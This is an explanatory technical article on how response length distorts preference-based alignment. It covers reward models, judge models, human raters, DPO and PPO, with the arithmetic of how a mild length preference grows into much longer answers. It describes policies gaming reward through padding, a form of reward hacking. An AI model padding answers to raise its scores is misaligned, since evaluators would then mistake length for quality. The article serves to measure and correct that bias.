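# Response length as a confound in preference-based alignment

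## Preference training and why length complicates its scores

Preference-based alignment methods use comparisons between answers to shape how a language model behaves. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer people pick. Developers adopted comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT in 2022.

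Models usually write longer answers after preference training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites six earlier projects that noticed this growth and mostly attributed it to a quirk of the training algorithm. Human raters and automatic graders often favour longer answers, so a helpfulness score can rise because the answers got better, because they got longer, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

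### The training pipeline

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with unrelated text about internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the properties of the calendar year 2009.

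Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the question and then stop, instead of drifting. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-word training on them, but count errors only on the answer, not on the prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for this step; Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, called the reference model below, and measures how far the model has since moved from it.

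Each record in the preference data holds a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>. "Chosen" means only that the answer was preferred to the other one; as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. The label does not include the rater's reason, so a preference for the clearer explanation is recorded the same way as a preference for the longer one.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

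$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *P* is the probability that a rater prefers answer 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time; a gap of 1 gives the better one about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

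averaged over the data, which pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and rewards from two different reward models do not compare. The formula also has no separate slot for quality. If longer answers win more often in the data, for whatever reason, then giving long answers higher rewards lowers the loss.

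In the last step the policy, meaning the model under training, starts as a copy of the reference model and changes so as to earn more reward. Left to itself, this process tends to find odd text that scores well and reads badly, so developers add a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

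The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset *D*. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice, β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) is subtracted from each answer's reward, so an answer is penalized more if it is much more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

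The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where *Z*(*x*) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one of them has a reward 0.405 higher, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters pick it 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes that answer nearly 60 times as often as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it moves in this direction: a mild preference in the reward model becomes a strong habit in the policy. A mild preference for length is no exception.

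Developers have several ways of pursuing this objective, and four names come up constantly.

The original recipe uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and another network predicts the expected score at each token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens that lead to better results than predicted become more probable. PPO keeps each update small by giving no further credit for changing a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the wanted direction.

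Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not use the predicting network. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers from the policy. Turning the formula for π\* around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that works directly on the preference pairs:

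$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Training with this loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change. Researchers often use this method as a baseline for the training methods.

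By 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes that also include large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In these recipes, the preference stage mainly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and response length falls into that category.

### How developers score helpfulness

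The easiest score to obtain is the reward itself. Developers take prompts that the policy has not trained on, have the reward model grade the answers before and after training, and report the difference. Training maximises this reward, so a rise shows that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that the answers serve readers better.

A human win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's, so 50% means no preference either way. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often labellers preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public site where a visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and the gap between two models' ratings can be converted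 into an expected win rate.

Human votes are slow and expensive, so much published work relies on a judge model, a language model that picks the better answer in a person's place. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used example, AlpacaEval. The model under test and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The benchmark's designers shuffled the order of the two answers because judges can favour an answer for its position. They did not correct for length because they found that human raters shared the judge's length bias on the data they examined.

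A reward, a vote and a judge's probability each combine accuracy, tone, layout and length into one number, without showing how much each contributed. The effect of length varies between graders in both size and direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older type of reward model favors wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones overcorrect and penalize them. Each grader therefore needs its own test for "length bias", a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants.

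### One result, three explanations

Suppose a developer compares a model after preference training with the reference model, which is the same model before that training. The trained model wins 60 of 100 comparisons. Its answers average 300 words, while the reference model's average 150. One of the prompts asks how to descale a kettle.

The content of the trained model's answers may have improved. In that case, it gives the right proportion of vinegar to water where the reference model got it wrong, and raters would have noticed at any length. It would still win 60 times if its answers were cut to 150 words with the substance intact.

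The trained model may instead have learned only to write more words. In that case, it gives the same steps as before but restates the question first, says everything twice, and closes with an offer of further help, and hurried raters mistake the extra length for thoroughness. At 150 words, it would win only half of the comparisons.

Alternatively, the extra words may be useful. They include instructions to boil and discard a kettleful of water before making tea, and a warning never to mix vinegar with bleach. A 150-word answer has no room for these, and the model again wins 50.

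Padding and useful additions produce the same pair of win rates, 60% as written and 50% at equal length, though only padding is a defect. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer can be more informative. The Bradley-Terry formula does not separate the two cases either, because a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405, and any mixture of content and length that adds up to 0.405 yields the same 60%. A real model will probably show all three patterns, in proportions that differ from prompt to prompt.

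### Confounder or mediator

Statistics has two words for a third factor that gets tangled up in a comparison, and they call for different treatment.

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can create a link between them even when neither influences the other. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* uses the example of smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and cancer. People with yellow fingers get more cancer, but washing their hands would not lower their risk. The link disappears when smokers are compared only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers. Adjusting for a confounder in this way brings the estimate closer to the truth.

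A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give diet as an example. People's social and economic position influences what they eat, which influences their heart health. The part of the effect that runs through diet is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. A study that holds diet fixed measures only the direct effect, which may be worth knowing but is not the whole effect of social position on heart disease.

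When preference training itself makes the answers longer, length is strictly a mediator, because training changes length and length changes the score. Length cannot confound the comparison in the kettle example, since the longer answers came after the training and so cannot have caused it. *The Confounder-Mediator Dilemma* uses timing to make the same distinction for obesity and exposure to a group of industrial chemicals. Obesity is a confounder of the chemicals' effect on health if it precedes exposure and a mediator if it follows. Length would be a confounder in a survey of models with and without preference training if developers tended to give the training to models that already wrote at length. Schuler and colleagues warn that analysts generally cannot tell from statistics alone which role a variable plays, so they have to know how the data came about.

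Language model researchers still use the word "confounder". Stiennon and colleagues called summary length "a confounding factor" in 2020 and adjusted their results for it. Dubois and colleagues call length a known confounder in one place and an undesirable mediator elsewhere in the same paper. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preference judgements as "confounded by output length". The usage is too established to change, and it does little harm as long as nobody chooses a remedy based on the name.

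The raw 60% win rate reflects the total effect of training on these raters' choices. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the rate would be if both answers were equally long. It is meant to capture the direct effect, the part that does not operate through length. The length-controlled rate is the better guide to quality when the added words are padding, but it discards part of a real improvement when they carry the warning about bleach.

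Holding a mediator fixed can also create a link that was not there before, a hazard that *The Confounder-Mediator Dilemma* lists as collider bias. Suppose someone compares only 200-word answers. The trained model writes at length, so its 200-word answers may be mostly replies to easy questions, while those from the terser reference model may be mostly replies to hard ones. Matching the answers on length would then mean that the two models are no longer compared on similar prompts.

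## Testing preference data and reward models for a length preference

A developer can test for a length preference before training any policy, while the problem is still easy to fix. The preference data and the reward model need separate tests, because a reward model can depend on length much more than its training labels do.

### Always picking the longer answer

The simplest test requires no model. It measures how often the chosen answer in a preference pair is the one with more words, excluding pairs with equal word counts. If the labels were unrelated to length, the longer answer would be chosen about half the time.

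Singhal and colleagues tested the rule of always picking the longer answer on three public datasets. It matched the preferred answer in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. It matched in 59.6% of pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. The rate was highest in RLCD, at 63.1%, and a human taste for long answers cannot explain it because RLCD had no human raters. A language model wrote both answers, with prompts used to make one of them worse (by asking for unhelpful output, for example), and the worse one was labelled as rejected.

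With only 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 52% could easily be due to chance. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs, which brings the standard error below 0.4 points, so its result of 55.7% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The accuracy of a trained reward model is a good benchmark for how well length alone predicts preferences. Singhal and colleagues built reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model. On held-out pairs, these agreed with the preference label 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack Exchange and 80% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six percentage points more accurate than a rule that picks the response with more words.

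Counting how often the longer answer was chosen is a better test for a length preference than comparing average lengths. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. These small gaps may be harmless, but averages don't show how often the longer answer was chosen. For example, chosen and rejected answers would have the same average length if the chosen answer were 100 characters longer in 60% of pairs and 150 characters shorter in the other 40%.

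The direction of the preference can also change with the difference in length between the two answers. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, compares human annotators with GPT-4o. Both leaned towards the longer answer when the difference was moderate, but the humans leaned towards the shorter one when it was very large. Neither tendency was strong. A single accuracy for the whole dataset would average the two human tendencies, so it helps to compute accuracy separately for small, medium and large differences.

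Whatever the figure, it describes an imbalance and does not prove a bias, because useful additions can raise it just as padding can.

### Reward and length among answers to one prompt

The corresponding test for a reward model is to sample several answers to the same prompt from the reference model, score each one, and compute the Pearson correlation between reward and length, which runs from −1 to 1. A handful of answers gives a very noisy correlation, so the result should be averaged over several hundred prompts.

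Singhal and colleagues used eight answers per prompt to measure the correlation between length and reward. For their standard reward models, the correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in reward that is associated with length, which is roughly half on WebGPT, 30% on Stack Exchange and 45% on RLCD.

Rewards are not comparable between prompts, because only the gap between two answers to the same prompt counts in training. Pooling answers across prompts can therefore give a misleading correlation between length and reward. Suppose a reward model happens to score answers to recipe requests, which are long, higher than answers to sums, which are short. The pooled correlation is then positive even if length never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt, which is the choice that policy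 training and best-of-*n* sampling depend on.

The correlation between length and reward is not always strongly positive. It was about −0.3 when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. They think this is unsurprising because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong preference

The Bradley-Terry formula partly explains how a 55.7% preference for longer answers in the labels can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward in the reward model. A reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would, after training on WebGPT, learn a reward gap of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, which corresponds to a 55.7% chance that the longer answer is preferred. That probability is correct, but the model would rank the longer answer higher in every pair.

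A real reward model also responds to content, and the correlation depends on how much. Write the reward as *aℓ* + *q*. Here *ℓ* is an answer's length compared with other answers to the same prompt, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and *q* is everything else that affects the reward, with a standard deviation of *s* and no relation to length. Then

$$\text{correlation of reward with length} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + s^2}}$$

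Suppose the weight on length is *a* = 0.23. If the reward model has learned a lot about content, so that *s* = 1, the correlation between reward and length is only 0.22. If it has learned little, so that *s* = 0.22, the correlation is 0.72, even though the weight on length is the same. A high correlation can therefore result from learning little about content as easily as from putting a large weight on length.

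Singhal and colleagues found evidence of this by tracking individual training pairs over five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. They called the average of these differences the "confidence" for the pair. A large positive value means that the reward model scored the chosen answer much higher on average, which matches the label, and a large negative value means that it scored the rejected answer much higher. A value near zero means that it scored the two about the same.

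Most pairs stayed near zero, so the reward models had learned to separate only a minority of their own training examples. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the accuracy of picking the longer answer rose steadily with confidence. When a reward model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, even if the label favored the shorter one. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest imbalance in its labels and the highest correlation in its reward model.

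Reward models probably come to prefer length because it is easy to learn. The responses in nearly every pair differ in length, and the difference always takes the same form, while a particular factual mistake appears in a few pairs at most. Each pair shifts the model only slightly towards length, but the shifts add up. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples has an outsized influence. When they removed the pairs near zero and trained on the rest, the same pattern reappeared.

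These pairs may be easy because the longer answer is plainly better, at least where the reward model agrees with the label. That does not explain the model's confident mistakes, unless most of those labels are wrong. Balancing the lengths in RLCD still left a correlation of 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels is not the whole cause. Model size was not the main bottleneck either, since reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate.

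### Edit tests

The pick-the-longer rule and the correlation both use unedited answers, which may differ in many ways besides length. In an edit test, an evaluator deliberately changes an answer, and the reward model scores both versions.

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test for a length preference in 2020. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries of Reddit posts, which made some summaries shorter and others longer. A different labeller then judged which version was better, without knowing which had been edited, and the reward models scored the same pairs.

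| Effect of the improvement on length | 1.3B reward model prefers it | 6.7B reward model prefers it | Humans prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

Sizes are in billions of parameters. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for humans, but they have the same implication.

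People also preferred the lengthening edits more often than the shortening ones, by 12.4 points. Perhaps adding a missing fact improves a summary more than cutting a spare phrase does, or perhaps the labellers had a length bias of their own. The difference was 23.2 points for both the 1.3B and 6.7B reward models, 10.8 points more than for people, even though the larger model preferred the improved summary more often for both kinds of edit.

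The same paper has a cruder check that is easy to copy. The researchers used a post's title as its summary and compared it with the same title written twice, which is longer but no more thorough. The 1.3B reward model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases, but the 6.7B model did so in only 58.4%.

Anyone repeating the edit test today needs some edits that improve a response by lengthening it and others that improve it by shortening it, raters who did not write the edits, and a human preference rate for each type of edit. Without the human rates, a reward model that correctly scores useful additions higher would look biased toward length.

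### Where reward models stand in 2026

These measurements are all of reward models from 2020 and 2023. *One Bias After Another* covers five reward models that are newer or still widely known, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the reward model leaderboard RewardBench 2. The paper's edit test uses GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers.

The researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt each problem 100 times, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. These were about equally long, 171 and 184 words on average. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and the same final answer, which brought the average to 477 words. A reward model succeeds on a problem if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity did not matter, it would succeed equally often whether the correct solution was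 concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Success, concise correct answer | Success, verbose correct answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model shows the length preference most clearly. It cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, and it appears competent only when the correct solution is much longer.

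The four newer models instead penalize verbosity. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and *One Bias After Another* interprets the drop as overcorrection. The rewriting could also explain part of the drop, since a small model that stretches a solution to nearly three times its length will probably write some clumsy text, which a reward model may be right to score lower. But a penalty so large that a wrong solution scores higher than a correct one is harder to defend. For the AllenAI model, verbosity alone reduced the success rate from 81% to little more than 50%.

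The same five models look quite different when measured by correlation. The next table gives the average within-prompt correlation for the AlpacaEval instructions and GSM8K, with 64 answers per prompt, and the pooled correlation over all answers in RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K | Pooled, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
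| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | +0.02 | +0.27 |

Within a prompt, the four newer models' scores have almost no correlation with length on the mathematics problems and a weak one on the general instructions. These values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023, although the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different. The pooled column alone makes all five models appear to favour long answers.

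The near-zero correlations on GSM8K are consistent with the large drops in the edit test on the same problems. Ordinarily sampled answers probably seldom reach 477 words, so the correlations cover the usual range of lengths, while the edit test covers an extreme. Both tests are useful because a policy can move out of the usual range during training.

Reward models do not overcorrect in every setting. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested another five on pairs from Arena votes in which an answer's style conflicts with the voters' choice. They averaged 32.8%, and only one scored above the 50% expected from guessing. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, to which three of the models in the tables belong, scored 22.9%. "Style" here includes formatting, confidence and other surface features as well as length, so the result does not isolate length. But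 it suggests that a reward model can penalise padding in arithmetic and still reward elaborate answers in open conversation. The only safe course is to test the model on prompts like those in the planned training run.

### Judge models and human raters

A judge model can supply the preference labels as well as the final win rate, so its length bias can enter at both ends of a project. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a measure that needs only pairs with a known correct answer:

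$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the correct answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of +20 points. The differences in the GSM8K edit test measure nearly the same thing. However, an edit test holds the problem fixed, while in ready-made pairs the questions with short correct answers may be harder.

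In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The scores ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT-4o to +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. On 50 pairs, −0.12 amounts to six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, which may be chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer by 20 verdicts or more, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

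Soumik added 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other broke off early. All five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o and Claude favor useful length even though they do not favor padding. It proves little about the other three judges, since a preference for length alone would produce the same verdicts.

Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of these judges. When the content was identical, four of the five strongly preferred Markdown (the markup behind headings and bullet points) to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs. Long answers tend to have more headings and bullet points, so a length test that does not match the formatting of the two answers may measure a preference for formatting instead.

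*AudioJudge* (2025) tests judge models for a length preference using pairs of spoken answers that people rated as ties, where one transcript is at least five tokens longer than the other. Every judge tested significantly favoured the longer answer. If human raters also have a length bias, a tie suggests that the longer answer had slightly worse content. The test therefore measures how far a judge's length bias exceeds the raters', and a judge with the same bias as the raters would pass.

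The judges in *AudioJudge* still ranked the competing systems much as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. In the comparison that matters most for preference training, the bias always favours the same side, because the trained model's answers are consistently longer than the reference model's.

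Judges can also favour length when they score answers one at a time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question under the same judge, and controls for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the order. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points on a scoring rubric. On a set of medical conversations, the gain in rank was 1.66 places after two turns and 3.00 after six. These answers were unedited, so some of the gain may reflect extra medical content.

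Human raters also have a length bias. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measures it at +12.9% for people and +17.3% for judge models. This suggests that replacing a judge model with people would reduce the bias but leave most of it in place.

The length preference also appears in expert subjects. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the winning answers in clinical comparisons are systematically longer than the losing ones, and that preference scores are negatively related to the safety parts of a medical rubric. Safety does not explain why the longer answers won, though they may have had other merits.

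Developers often check their labels by measuring how much raters agree, but this does not detect a length bias. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how practising lawyers evaluate legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that raters may agree because they rely on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Validating a judge model against human votes has the same problem, because a model that shares the voters' preference for long answers will agree with them more often as a result.

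## How optimisation changes response length

Preference training often lengthens answers far more than the preference for longer answers in the data would suggest. The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen.

### Reweighting the length distribution

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy writes each answer with a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/β). Suppose the reward has two parts, *r* = *cℓ* + *q*. Here *ℓ* is the answer's length in tokens, *c* is the reward for each extra token, and *q* is everything else, which has no relation to length. Adding up the probabilities of all answers of the same length gives the policy's length distribution:

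$$p^*(\ell) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,\ell}{\beta}\Big)$$

The *q* part cancels because it multiplies the probability of every length by the same factor. This leaves the reference model's length distribution, tilted towards longer answers. The tilt depends only on *c*/β, so halving β lengthens answers exactly as much as doubling *c*, the reward for each token.

In a hypothetical example, a reference model's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and *c* is 0.002. An answer 100 tokens longer than its rival then earns 0.2 more reward, which gives it a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula if the two are otherwise equal. Most pairs differ by less than 100 tokens, so the longer answer would win only about 53% of the time overall, an effect that could easily go undetected in a sample of a few hundred pairs. But when β is 0.1, the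 best policy multiplies the odds of producing an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival by *e*², or about 7.4.

If the reference lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the tilt raises the mean by *cσ*²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Here the increase is 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 50 tokens, so the mean rises from 100 to 150.

Real lengths cannot be negative and usually have a long right tail, like a gamma distribution. The gamma density is proportional to *ℓ*<sup>*k*−1</sup>exp(−*ℓ*/*θ*), and setting *k* = 4 and *θ* = 25 gives the same mean and spread as before. Multiplying by exp(0.02*ℓ*) reduces the exponential decay rate from 0.04 per token to 0.02. This doubles *θ*, so the mean becomes 200 tokens instead of 150.

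| β | *c*/β | Mean length, bell curve | Mean length, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 110 | 111 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 125 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.06 | 0.033 | 183 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 200 | grows to the token cap |

At β = 0.05 the tilt cancels the decay completely. The density is then proportional to *ℓ*³, which keeps rising, so only the developer's cap on answer length stops the growth. With a cap of 1,000 tokens the mean would be 800. A seemingly modest reduction in β, from 0.1 to 0.05, therefore changes the effect from a doubling of length to growth that is unbounded without a cap.

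Real data can be more skewed than this example. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses dialogue data in which preferred answers have a mean length of 80 tokens but a median of 57, with a standard deviation of 74.

The KL penalty only weakly limits length because it penalises answers that the reference model would rarely write, and fairly long answers are not rare. In the bell-curve case, raising the mean by 50 tokens produces a KL divergence of only 0.5. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.05 from the reward, while the extra length adds 0.1.

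The example assumes that every extra token earns the same reward at any length. Real reward models may level off or turn against very long answers. A more general result covers those cases. For any reward, as the penalty weakens and 1/β rises from zero, the mean length of the best policy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own answers to one prompt. If its longer answers score higher, they become more common and the mean rises. If they score lower, the mean falls. In the bell-curve case the covariance stays at 0.002 × 2,500 = 5 throughout, so moving 1/β from 0 to 10 adds 50 tokens. In the gamma case the answers also become more varied in length as they grow, which raises the covariance and speeds up the growth.

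The covariance between reward and length can also change sign during optimisation. If a reward model scores 300-token answers above 200-token ones but gives low scores to 1,000-token ones, optimisation would lengthen answers up to a point and then hold them there. The covariance measured on the reference model's answers therefore predicts how length changes at first, but not where it settles.

### Growth under PPO

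Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs show how large the growth can be. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, first with β at 0.04 and then at 0.12. For a baseline, they sampled eight answers per prompt from the reference model and kept the longest. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Reference model | PPO, β = 0.04 | PPO, β = 0.12 | Longest of eight reference answers |
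|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 141 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 250 | 249 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 117 |

With the weaker penalty, answers grew by 130% on WebGPT, 59% on RLCD and 27% on Stack Exchange. The three reward models' correlations with length, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.55, fall in the same order, as one would expect from the covariance formula. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Stack Exchange answers had little room to grow because the reference model already wrote close to the length limit.

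Tripling the penalty β removed most of the length growth on WebGPT but made little difference on Stack Exchange, and the RLCD answers were slightly longer. The formula describes the optimal policy, but a real run may stop well before reaching it. If the run with the weaker penalty stopped before that penalty limited it much, a stronger penalty would change little.

The stronger penalty also lowered rewards on all three datasets, and simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to those from standard PPO only 43% to 45% of the time. Part of that loss may reflect shorter answers, because the raters were language models that may favour length themselves, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of PPO's gains with them. A larger β restricts everything the policy might learn, not only length, and raising it further kept the training from converging.

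### Growth under best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling also lengthens answers if the reward model favours length, but the selected answer cannot be longer than the longest of the *n* candidates. The last column of the table therefore gives the upper limit for best-of-eight with any reward model.

If reward and length both follow bell curves, the expected growth in length is roughly the growth from always taking the longest candidate, multiplied by the correlation between reward and length. On WebGPT, that is 0.72 × 41, or about 30 tokens, which gives an estimated mean length of 130 tokens. The same calculation gives estimated means of about 228 tokens on Stack Exchange and 98 on RLCD.

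PPO reached 230 tokens on WebGPT, far above the ceiling of 141 for any method of choosing among eight reference answers. PPO changes the model that writes the answers, so each round of training can start from longer candidates than the last, whereas best-of-*n* always draws on the same reference distribution. Increasing *n* lengthens the selected answers, but slowly. Under the bell-curve assumption, going from 8 candidates to 64 multiplies the growth in length by only about 1.6.

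Best-of-*n* sampling is a low-compute way to preview how training will change response length. If the highest-scoring of eight responses from the reference model is consistently longer than the average one, training against the same reward model will push the policy towards longer responses too.

### Why DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose length bias a policy could exploit, but it still makes answers longer. Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. They report that the DPO models wrote answers twice as long on average, with lengths well outside the range of the training data, and that smaller values of β gave longer answers.

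The length imbalance in the preference data was much smaller. Preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

Minimising the training loss raises the implicit reward, β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answers are systematically longer, the updates encourage verbosity (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

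Length also makes it easy for the policy to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes add up. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, a chosen answer of 200 tokens gains 2 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 1. The gap widens by 1 in favour of the chosen answer, even though the log-probability of every token rose by the same amount.

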